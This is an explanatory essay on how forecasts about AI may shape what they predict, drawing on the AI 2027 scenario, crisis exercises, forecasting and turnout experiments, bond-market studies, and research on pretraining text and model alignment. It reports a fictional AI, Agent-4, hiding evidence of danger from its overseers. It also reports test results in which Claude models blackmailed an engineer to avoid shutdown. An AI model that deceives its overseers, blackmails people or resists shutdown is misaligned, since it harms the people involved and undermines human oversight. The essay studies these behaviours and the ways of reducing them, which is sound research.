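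In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that can work out what evidence of danger would alarm the committee and keep it from appearing. People become more trusting with every week that passes without a disaster, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Engineers cut the links between the copies of Agent-4 and question them separately, and the copies contradict one another. The committee had no proof when it voted, and it gets proof only because it voted to slow down. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the pause, as the opponents predicted, and the President makes up for this by transferring other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain.

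Waiting for results is much more dangerous here than in the earlier decisions, because the system under observation controls what the observers see. But the slowdown ending requires Agent-4 to be less far-sighted than it seems elsewhere. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why Agent-4 lets the company cut its links when it could have foreseen that it was about to be caught. Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection, and answered that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at company politics, or that the committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight. He also accepted that readers could take the objection as a reason to find the ending less plausible.

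### Does describing a race encourage one?

Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal in *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". In a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they deny any wish to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" They recommend neither of the scenario's endings as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

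In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation, Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, argued that a detailed story by people who advertise their forecasting record makes the future look inevitable, regardless of any footnote. A friend of hers who works in AI safety had found the scenario discouraging. She compared the effect to venture capital, where excitement about a product attracts money, which then makes the product win. She also found it bleak that humanity's fate in the scenario depends on how two committee members vote. She said the forecasters underrated people's ability to coordinate, and thought they should have waited so they could publish their policy recommendations at the same time.

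According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy either, but did not expect the scenario to influence people that much. He said that recommendations would follow, and that they would make more sense to readers who knew where things were heading.

He was less relaxed when Sun asked him the same question. He worried that AI companies could use the scenario in investor presentations, or say "But China!" to justify cutting corners on safety. He defended the scenario by saying that companies would otherwise find another excuse, and that the public needs to know about the danger. He compared keeping quiet to telling passengers on a bus heading for a cliff not to mention the cliff in case the driver accelerates.

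This defence assumes that the story hardly affects the companies but does affect the public. Kokotajlo offers no evidence for this, though it is possible, since the companies had already made up their minds and most of the public had not. Sun also asked whether language models might learn to seize power by reading about it. Kokotajlo replied that a company whose AI could go wrong because of a story should not trust that AI even after deleting the story.

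*AI 2027* forecasts a world in which nobody published the scenario. It includes the effects of a different warning, a leaked memo about an AI takeover that leads to the committee and the vote once it is public, but not the effects of its own publication. The forecast therefore applies to the real world only if readers' reactions make little difference. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, some of them in government. Accounting for their reactions would have required finding a fixed point for a whole story, which is far harder than finding one for a single probability.

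### A plan that its authors want to come true

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it does hope will fulfil itself. The group introduced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

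In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains how the group wrote the plan. He contributed some of its text but gives only his own opinions. In the plan, the United States is wise "by narrative fiat" and makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart the Americans when that benefits it. The plan partly resembles backcasting, because the group chose the outcome it wanted, but the story is told forwards, year by year, and other countries' reactions have to be believable. Alexander says Kokotajlo means the plan as a minimum standard, so that voters who hear a politician's proposal for AI can ask where it leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A.

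The plan depends on an agreement that both governments will keep even if each expects the other to cheat. In *AI 2027*, human diplomats discuss a treaty in December 2027 but never reach such an agreement, because neither side believes that the technology for checking compliance would keep the other honest. The invented numbers below, which give the value of each outcome to one government, show why expectations about verification matter so much.

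| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down, cheating goes unnoticed | 10 | 0 |
| Slow down, inspectors catch cheating early | 10 | 3 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

If cheating would go unnoticed, the government should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 57 percent chance that its rival will too. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the government to resume racing before it fell far behind, the threshold drops to 25 percent. Alexander wants an agreement that works without any trust. Inspection would then have to raise the payoff for slowing down while the rival races from 3 to at least 4, so that a government would lose nothing by slowing down even if it were sure its rival would race. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, so an inspection system that both believe in makes each more willing to comply and more confident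 that the other will.

Plan A does this by controlling chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and the two governments order them to sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors from both countries check that the companies comply. The governments then trace existing chips by using sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. They move these chips to sites that each side's inspectors can visit. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

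The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It estimates that China would then need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. As a rough illustration, a computation that takes two months on all the chips would take about 11 years on 1.5 percent of them. But better chips and algorithms shorten this time, and might eventually let people train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers. Agreements also break down. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The plan is therefore for the United States and China to use the delay to make AI safe within a decade or two, while they can still rely on the agreement.

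In Plan A, China signs partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. This is believable as long as China expects to lose, but if Harms is right that it will keep pace, a tie is worth less to it. The same reasoning gives the United States a motive to refuse. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers unprecedented concessions, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In Plan A, the President accepts a tie because a series of alarming advances has convinced the American government that events are out of control. Plan A does not have to show that a real president would draw that conclusion, because it assumes a wise one. This is legitimate for a recommendation, but it leaves the President's change of mind, the step that most needs explaining, with the least explanation.

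Other critics reject the plan's purpose. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, a ten-year delay has large drawbacks and prevents nothing. Kokotajlo answered that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and that the benefits depend on avoiding the risks. In a discussion thread on *AI 2040* started by Tremlett (2026), a reader wondered whom such scenarios are for, since politicians ignore them. If so, Plan A cannot bring about its own adoption, however coherent it is. Kokotajlo does not forecast that governments will adopt it. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he also discussed the most likely alternatives, some of them disastrous.

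Some people would go further and dismantle the AI chip supply chain. This might make secret projects more dangerous. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage because the monitored projects have so many more, but it might gain a large advantage if nobody else had any chips.

### Testing a policy by writing it out

In 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed that people who recommend an AI policy should write a scenario in which somebody carries it out. Writing out their own plan had forced them to add a crash programme for verification technology earlier in the story, which changed what they wanted governments to do first. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, and says he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. An expected treaty has therefore already influenced grant recommendations,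 although they came from someone who helped write the plan.

The group also used the method to criticise laws that would make AI companies liable for harm. Suppose such a law is in force in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain has to decide about Agent-4. If the company continues, it may lose control of its AI, and if it stops, DeepCent may overtake it within two months. The prospect of a lawsuit years later will hardly sway executives who believe so much is at stake.

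The result of a test like this depends heavily on the scenario. The liability law fails in a scenario where everything is decided within weeks, but it might work well if AI caused a series of smaller accidents over ten years and courts had time to rule on them. Advocates could also choose a scenario in which their own policy succeeds. The method is better at exposing missing steps, such as equipment that nobody has started to develop, than at comparing two complete policies.

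### Crisis exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people act out a crisis, each playing a government, a company or some other participant. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise with about a dozen players. The roles included the President of the United States, his chief of staff, and a rogue AI, played by the writer. One man represented everyone working on AI safety.

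Expectations shape the game before anyone makes a move. The organisers had decided that AI would develop as fast as in *AI 2027*, so every player knew that superhuman AI was coming by the end of 2027. A real president would have to choose among advisers who disagreed about this. Players also do what they expect the people they represent would do, so a move by "China" shows what a player, often an American, believes about Chinese leaders.

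Players sometimes base their moves on guesses about what future AI could do. Kokotajlo recalls that players in one of the wargames behind *AI 2027* asked their AI systems to invent a reliable lie detector. Both countries could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made one much easier to accept. But the president also used the device to test the loyalty of his own staff, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo's group had not thought of this possibility. An exercise can produce valuable ideas like this even if no real official would behave like the players.

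The instructions given to players can also determine who wins. In one run of the AI Futures exercise, the organisers made the American government competent and very worried about AI, much as in Plan A. The government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another run, the organisers gave those qualities to China and told the other players to behave as they thought their real counterparts would. The AIs won easily. A player in both games attributed this partly to China's weaker bargaining position. That may be true of the real world too, but two games with different players cannot establish it.

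*Intelligence Rising*, an older exercise, has teams play the United States, China and large AI developers as they compete over several rounds. Drawing on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games in four years, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report that races between the teams were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and that cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The difficulty of keeping agreements fits Plan A's emphasis on inspection.

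These patterns are weak evidence about what officials would do. All 43 games shared a basic design, so a recurring pattern may come from the rules. The findings also rest on what facilitators noticed, and facilitators who already think races are dangerous may be more likely to notice them. Players who start a war don't face voters or generals, or live with the consequences. People who spend an afternoon on a game about AI catastrophe are probably more worried about AI than most officials, and they expect a crisis because the game is about one.

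The exercises and the scenarios also influence each other. *AI 2027* drew on wargames, and players in later wargames started from its pace of AI development. If those players race as OpenBrain and DeepCent do, their behaviour is partly a response to the scenario, so it cannot count as independent confirmation of it.

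## Experiments on people and on language models

Players in a crisis exercise all start from the same scenario, so nobody can see what they would have done without it. Randomised experiments, like the one on teachers' expectations, have a comparison group. Researchers have run such experiments on prices, votes and company plans, and more recently have varied the text that language models learn from.

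### Markets made of forecasts

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants repeatedly predict a price that depends on their predictions. They do not trade. A computer averages their forecasts, works out how businesses that believed the average would behave, and announces the resulting price. Participants then forecast the next price. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), which simulates such an experiment with language models, describes the market as a loop in which past prices shape expectations and expectations set the current price. The market therefore has feedback from both outcomes and expectations.

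*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) compared two kinds of market. Their earlier working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes the sessions, which took place in Amsterdam in 2003. The researchers divided 78 people, mostly students, into 13 markets of six, ran each market for 50 periods and paid up to half a euro for each accurate forecast.

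Six markets had negative feedback. Participants advised producers, who make more when they expect a high price and so push the price down. The other seven had positive feedback, because participants advised investors, who buy more when they expect a high price and so push it up. If a is the average forecast, the price p is

negative feedback: p = 60 − (20/21)(a − 60) + noise

positive feedback: p = 60 + (20/21)(a − 60) + noise

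The noise is small, usually less than one unit. Both rules have the same fixed point, since a forecast of 60 produces a price of about 60. Participants did not know either formula.

With negative feedback, prices swung widely at first and then settled near the correct price of 60, usually before the tenth period. With positive feedback, participants agreed with one another much sooner, but on the wrong price. In one market that *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) uses as an illustration, they converged on about 30 within two or three periods, and the price then drifted slowly up and down around 60. In some other markets, it was still unclear after 50 periods whether the price would ever settle.

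The formulas explain much of the difference. The table leaves out the noise.

| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Price if all six forecast 30 | 88.6 | 31.4 |
| Error of each forecaster | 58.6 | 1.4 |
| Price if five forecast 30 and one forecasts 60 | 83.8 | 36.2 |
| Error of each of the five | 53.8 | 6.2 |
| Error of the one | 23.8 | 23.8 |

A shared mistake leads to large forecast errors with negative feedback and very small ones with positive feedback. A participant who knew that 60 was the fixed point would forecast better than the others in a negative market and worse in a positive one. If everyone forecasts 30 and then moves halfway towards the resulting price, their next forecast is 59.3 in the negative market, which almost corrects the mistake, but only 30.7 in the positive market.

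Hommes explains the results with a model in which people switch among four simple rules, depending on which has worked best recently. Moving a forecast partway towards the last price works best with negative feedback, while following the trend works best with positive feedback, because the price rises if enough people expect it to. Participants earned close to the maximum payment in both kinds of market, so those who had settled on a wrong price had little reason to notice.

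Like the lone forecaster, an analyst who thinks an AI boom has gone too far could be right about what data centres will eventually earn and still do worse than her rivals for years. But the participants forecast only one period ahead. Evans, Hommes and colleagues show in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?* that, in a standard model of asset prices, feedback from expectations is weaker when people forecast further ahead. A forecast of AGI in ten years may therefore move today's prices less than a forecast of next quarter's chip sales.

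In all these markets, the computer is programmed so that forecasts move the price. The experiments show how people behave inside such a loop, but they cannot show how strong the loop is in the AI industry. The students also had 50 attempts at forecasting, whereas AGI will arrive at most once.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasts make it possible to test whether a published probability changes a choice. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, began by showing 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some her probability of winning, and some both. In the researchers' simulated polls, 55 percent of the vote corresponded to an 87 percent chance of winning. People who read "55 percent" expected her to get 56.5 percent of the vote. People who read "87 percent" expected her to win in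 a landslide, with 64.6 percent.

The researchers then ran a voting game with 1,171 other people. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random in each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and made the player's team more likely to win. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it was defeated. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast that supposedly came from a poll of the participants, though the researchers had picked the numbers at random. A forecast 20 points from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percent, and one 40 points from even odds reduced it by 6.9 percent. The projected share of the vote had no detectable effect.

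This is good evidence that a probability can change a choice that costs money, but weaker evidence that forecasts change who wins. A forecast is self-defeating only if it keeps more of the leader's supporters at home than of her opponent's, and Westwood and colleagues found no sign in the game that it mattered which team was ahead. Their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 relies instead on the observation that the audience for forecasting websites leaned towards the Democrats.

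The study started an argument, which Gelman (2020) describes in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. The forecaster Nate Silver said that the paper should not have been published. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had found the same distortion of beliefs in their own experiments, but no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. A member of Westwood's team replied that 93 percent of their survey respondents said they would vote, so a survey could hardly show an effect, whereas voting in the game cost money. Gelman concluded that probabilities do make people's beliefs too extreme, but he did not know whether this could swing an election.

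*One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports a harder test, using official turnout records. In 2010 the researchers showed voters in 13 American states either the closest or the least close recent poll on their state's race for governor. Beforehand, the typical voter put the chance of a margin under 100 votes at 10 percent. Those who saw the close poll raised their estimates by 2.5 percentage points on average, but were no more likely to vote. In 2014 the researchers mailed similar information to about 80,000 households and could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points.

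The two studies are compatible, because Gerber and colleagues sent people poll results in their field experiment, and poll-style numbers had no detectable effect in the voting game either. Still, the field experiment is a clear case of a forecast people believed but did not act on. Someone who votes out of duty, or because a friend drives her to the polling station, has no reason to change her plans when the race looks closer.

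### Growth forecasts given to companies

Companies have more reason than voters to adjust to a forecast, and an experiment in New Zealand tracked what they did after receiving one. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions*, Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2022) surveyed the managers of about 4,000 firms from June 2021. They asked what each firm planned to do about prices, jobs and investment over the next six months, then randomly assigned it to one of four groups. They gave the first group no information. They told the second that professional forecasters expected the economy to grow by 4 percent that year, and the third that the forecasters were "quite uncertain", with a gap of 3.1 percentage points between their optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. The fourth group received both pieces of information.

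Six months later, about 2,000 of the firms reported what they had done. Where the information had made managers more uncertain about the economy, firms had set lower prices, employed fewer people and invested less than they had planned. They were also less likely to invest in new technology or open new facilities. Wages did not change. Half the firms had dropped out, but at similar rates in all four groups, so the dropout probably does not explain the result.

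Uncertainty had these effects separately from the level of growth that managers expected. This suggests that the spread of AI forecasts matters as well as their average. Two sets of forecasts could both have an average AGI date of 2035, with one ranging from 2033 to 2037 and the other from 2028 to 2060. If chip makers respond like the New Zealand firms, they would build less after reading the second set. GATE's planner also invested less when the extent of automation was uncertain.

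Kumar and colleagues also asked managers how they would respond to greater uncertainty, and the answers broadly matched the experiment's findings. This is encouraging for efforts to estimate a response function by interviewing executives. But the managers were answering about ordinary economic ups and downs, which they had all lived through, unlike the arrival of AGI.

The forecasts in the experiment were already public, so they could change a firm's plans only if its managers had not been paying attention to them. The head of an AI laboratory has probably read most of the forecasts an experimenter could show her. The study also did not test whether the forecasts changed New Zealand's growth. Small cutbacks by two thousand firms would be hard to detect in national statistics, and many of the firms in the study had no reason to cut back.

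### Telling the public about AI risk

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern.

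The result bears on a common complaint that scenarios like AI 2027 draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. At least over the few minutes of a survey, worrying more about one danger did not make people worry less about another. But worry is an early step toward a decision. The voters who received close polls also changed their beliefs, and this did not change what they did.

A stronger test would copy the New Zealand design. Researchers could ask several hundred companies or local governments about their plans for AI, give half of them a credible timeline for AGI, and compare budgets and hiring a year later. Such a study could show whether a timeline changes plans, but not whether the changed plans bring AGI closer.

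### Forecasts as training text

Forecasts about AI could also affect AI without persuading anyone. Companies train language models to predict how a text continues, in a stage called pretraining. The text comes largely from the web and includes research on AI risk, film plots about murderous robots and scenarios such as AI 2027. If most of these texts describe AI systems that lie or seize power, a model told that it is an AI may behave the same way. The researcher Alex Turner proposed this hypothesis in 2025 and called it "self-fulfilling misalignment". An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

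Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by commercial standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The four sets of training text differed only in what they contained about AI. The first was ordinary web text. The researchers removed text about AI from the second using a list of blocked terms, which cut about 9 percent of the pretraining data. They added artificial documents to the other two, showing AI systems behaving badly in one and well in the other. These documents made up about 1 percent of each set.

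They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad choice. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written the questions from texts about AI safety. One comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 works out how to align its successor with itself. In the question, an AI can build a successor that is loyal to its developers' goals or one that only appears to be. The table shows how often each model made the bad choice.

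| Text about AI in the training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

For each article question, Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and makes the good choice, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. A model could therefore do well or badly on these questions just by learning the answers. The textbook questions are a fairer test because the researchers wrote no documents for them. On those questions, the documents showing good conduct worked just as well, but the documents showing bad conduct had no effect.

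Even on the article questions, the effect of the bad stories is hard to interpret. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the added stories moved the model from slightly better than chance, at 45 percent bad choices, to about chance, at 51 percent. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Two models trained on identical text can differ somewhat by luck, and nobody knows how large that difference would be here. Luck could account for part of the rise from 45 percent to 51, though it is a poor explanation for a fall from 45 percent to 9.

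Better evidence for Turner's hypothesis comes from the model trained on almost no text about AI, which made fewer bad choices on both sets of questions. This suggests that what people already write about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed favourable and neutral text as well as frightening text, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the missing text mattered. A model that knows little about AI may also handle these questions differently for some other reason.

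After pretraining, companies train a model further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers before releasing it. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same further training, and the model trained with good stories kept most of its advantage. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the good-stories model made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

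The model with bad stories now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen many clear examples of it. But when they added bad stories only near the end of pretraining, the harm survived the later training.

None of this measures the effect of a single publication. The added stories came to about 5 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the 500 billion in the main stage of pretraining. A scenario of 100,000 tokens would make up one part in 5 million. A famous scenario also leads to articles, arguments and imitations, but these would have to total about 50,000 times its length to match the share that the experiment tested.

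### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests in which AI systems from several companies faced invented dilemmas at work. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In May 2026 the company published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which explains how it reduced this behavior and attributes it mainly to a gap in safety training. Claude 4 had learned how to behave in conversations, but in the tests it could use tools and act by itself. Kutasov and colleagues think it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued in the way it had learned during pretraining, where it "most likely" learned what to expect of AI systems from science fiction.

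That last step is a belief about where the behaviour came from, whereas the experiments tested whether new text could change it. The researchers took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AI systems that act well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had not simply memorised the right answer. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

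A remedy can work without removing the original cause. Driving lessons reduce accidents, but this does not show that car chases in films caused them. To test the claim about science fiction, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without such fiction and see whether the blackmail stopped. Tice and colleagues came closer to that test with their filtered model, although it is much smaller and its filter removed far more than fiction.

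Kutasov and colleagues have some indirect evidence. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea that when the model is not playing the character it was trained to play, it relies on a general picture of how AI systems behave. It does not show whether that picture came from novels, news reports or safety research.

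Another of their results suggests that training can change the behaviour without stories about AI. They trained a model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. This small set of conversations, about 3 million tokens, cut misbehaviour in the tests to roughly zero. Because the AI in them only advises, the model was learning how to reason about right and wrong more than what an AI does when somebody threatens to switch it off.

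### When later training points the other way

If texts about AI shape a model mainly in situations that later training doesn't cover, it matters how easily later training can override their influence. Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which an AI chooses which of five ships to send on a trading voyage. Before training models for the job, they trained some on documents about dispatchers who obey a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

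The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive was right. When the researchers later made the two conflict, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the profit model chose profit 92 percent of the time. The documents had determined which motive each model usually followed, much as Turner's hypothesis would predict.

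A small change to the examples weakened the effect. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which profit and the charter conflicted and the AI chose profit. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although it had learned from 190 million tokens about dispatchers who obey the charter. When the replacement examples showed the AI choosing the charter instead, the profit model chose profit 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

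The documents also had only a weak effect on rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models examples of only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them.

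Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on documents about compassion for animals and found a similar weakness. The model scored 77 percent on a test of such compassion, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers, but the lead disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The model had seen only about 5 million tokens about compassion, roughly a thousandth of the amount Tice and colleagues added, which may explain why the effect wore off in this study and lasted in theirs.

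This fragility is partly reassuring for people who write frightening scenarios. If a few hundred clear examples can overturn what a model has learned from good stories, they may also overturn what it has learned from bad ones, as long as developers know which behaviour to demonstrate. The danger is greatest in situations that nobody thought to include in training, and Claude 4's blackmail seems to have happened in one of these. However, Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies publish little about this stage of training and may do it differently.

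### Choosing an answer and taking an action

Tice and colleagues tested 6.9-billion-parameter models on questions that required choosing between two answers in a single step. In real work, an AI agent may have to notice over many hours that it has a chance to deceive someone, then plan and carry out the deception. The researchers acknowledge that their models could not do this. The scores show which answer a model tends to choose when given the choice, not how often it would find an opportunity to deceive someone or succeed in doing so.

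A model's answers may also differ from its actions. In the shipping experiment, the charter model that had seen the 2 percent of conflicting examples still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but it chose profit when carrying out its work. A test that only asked about its values would have missed the change. Anthropic's blackmail tests are more realistic in this respect because the model can read and send emails, but the situations are still invented, and a capable model may recognise them as tests.

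The small models also do not show what happens in the largest ones. A larger model might absorb more from the stories in its training text, or might be better at distinguishing fiction from instructions. Companies also give their commercial models far more training after pretraining than Tice and colleagues gave theirs, including kinds they did not try.

Adding stories about well-behaved AI worked much better than removing text about AI. This is the most useful result for writers who are unsure whether to publish a grim scenario. Many of the helpful documents describe an AI that considers the harmful choice and rejects it, so they discuss the same dangers as the scenarios. Developers can add such documents without asking anyone to stop publishing. Tice and colleagues make an exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which a model could use to work out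 when someone is watching.

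## What financial markets and investment data show

Investors stake far more money on AI every day than any experimenter could offer participants, and the prices at which they trade depend on what they expect. Economists cannot randomly assign beliefs to investors, but they can measure how prices move when news about AI comes out. They can also add up what companies spend on computers to serve customers they do not yet have.

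### Bond yields around AI releases

An event study compares how a price moves around a type of event with how it moves at other times. If the price of wheat rises on the day of a drought forecast, a shipping strike may have caused the rise instead. Across 30 drought forecasts, the effects of strikes and other unrelated news should mostly cancel out, unless such news tends to fall on the same days as the forecasts.

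*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applied this method to US government bonds. A bond pays fixed sums in the future, so when demand raises its price, its yield (the interest rate a buyer earns by holding it) falls. The payments don't depend on any AI company's profits, so bond prices show more directly than share prices how much investors value future money. The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

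Long-term bond yields fell around these releases and were still lower about six weeks later. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3 percent. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because news had leaked. Outside testers often receive models early. For example, the evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

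Releases often come close together. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro all appeared within a week in November 2025. Many trading days therefore fall within the periods around several releases, so Andrews and Farboodi treated each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. This is accurate only if every release has a similar effect.

To test whether the falls were due to chance, they measured the change in yields around random dates, with as many in each calendar year as there were real releases, and repeated this 5,000 times. In a second test, they kept the real release dates and shifted the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allowed for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, but meant leaving out releases after early July 2025.

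They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus users' median forecast for the date of the first "general" AI moved earlier, as it did around the time of 17 releases, or later, as it did around the time of 13. Metaculus defines this AI as a single system that passes a demanding Turing test and several knowledge tests and has general robotic abilities. The table shows how likely a change in yields at least as extreme as the real one would be if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

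| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Forecast date moved earlier (17) | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast date moved later (13) | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence that yields fell is strongest for releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. It is weaker over the longer period, so there is better evidence that yields fell than that they stayed lower for six weeks. Over the shorter period, yields also tended to fall most around the releases that brought the forecast date forward most, but this relationship disappeared over the longer period.

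Andrews and Farboodi tested the result in several other ways. Dropping any one release made little difference, which matters because GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping two or three releases left the direction unchanged, though with some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant. For the 17 releases, the fall in long-maturity yields remained after adjusting for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. It was also unusually large compared with changes around Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, government bond auctions and major economic announcements. Yields fell around these releases in each of the three calendar periods they examined separately.

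Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, moved consistently around the releases. This is puzzling, because if investors were learning something important about AI, Nvidia's share price would be one of the first places to expect a reaction.

### Why good news for AI might lower yields

This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted, since in their theory both faster growth and extinction risk raise interest rates.

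If Andrews and Farboodi's simple model is right about saving, new releases must have led investors to expect slower consumption growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower investors' expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. Investors seem unlikely to have become that much more pessimistic about growth while forecasters were moving their predicted dates for general AI earlier. A lower estimated chance of an extreme outcome is more plausible, for instance if each new model looked useful and controllable.

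Expectations of extreme outcomes, such as human extinction, cannot fully explain the change in bond prices. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds worthless, so a change in its risk alone should move both prices by the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

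Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. In Maresca's later model, worried workers rush into safe assets. The economist Ricardo Caballero proposes instead that the gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save more of each extra dollar, pushing interest rates down. Low rates then support high share prices and more investment in AI, so optimism about AI helps finance the investment it encourages.

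Yields could also fall because AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, making the United States better able to repay its debt. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, and corporate bond yields fell too. Both findings count against this explanation, though good news about AI could also have made companies safer borrowers.

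None of these theories explains why yields did not rise when the forecast date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 supposedly disappointing releases were only slightly good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

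Whichever explanation is right, low interest rates are poor evidence that investors think advanced AI is far away, because good news about AI may help lower them. High rates are just as hard to interpret. *Proof Pending* (2026), from the asset manager AllianceBernstein, suggests that high long-term yields show investors expect AI to speed up growth. But inflation and government borrowing also affect the level of yields, which is why an event study looks at changes over a few weeks.

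### The opposite result for open models

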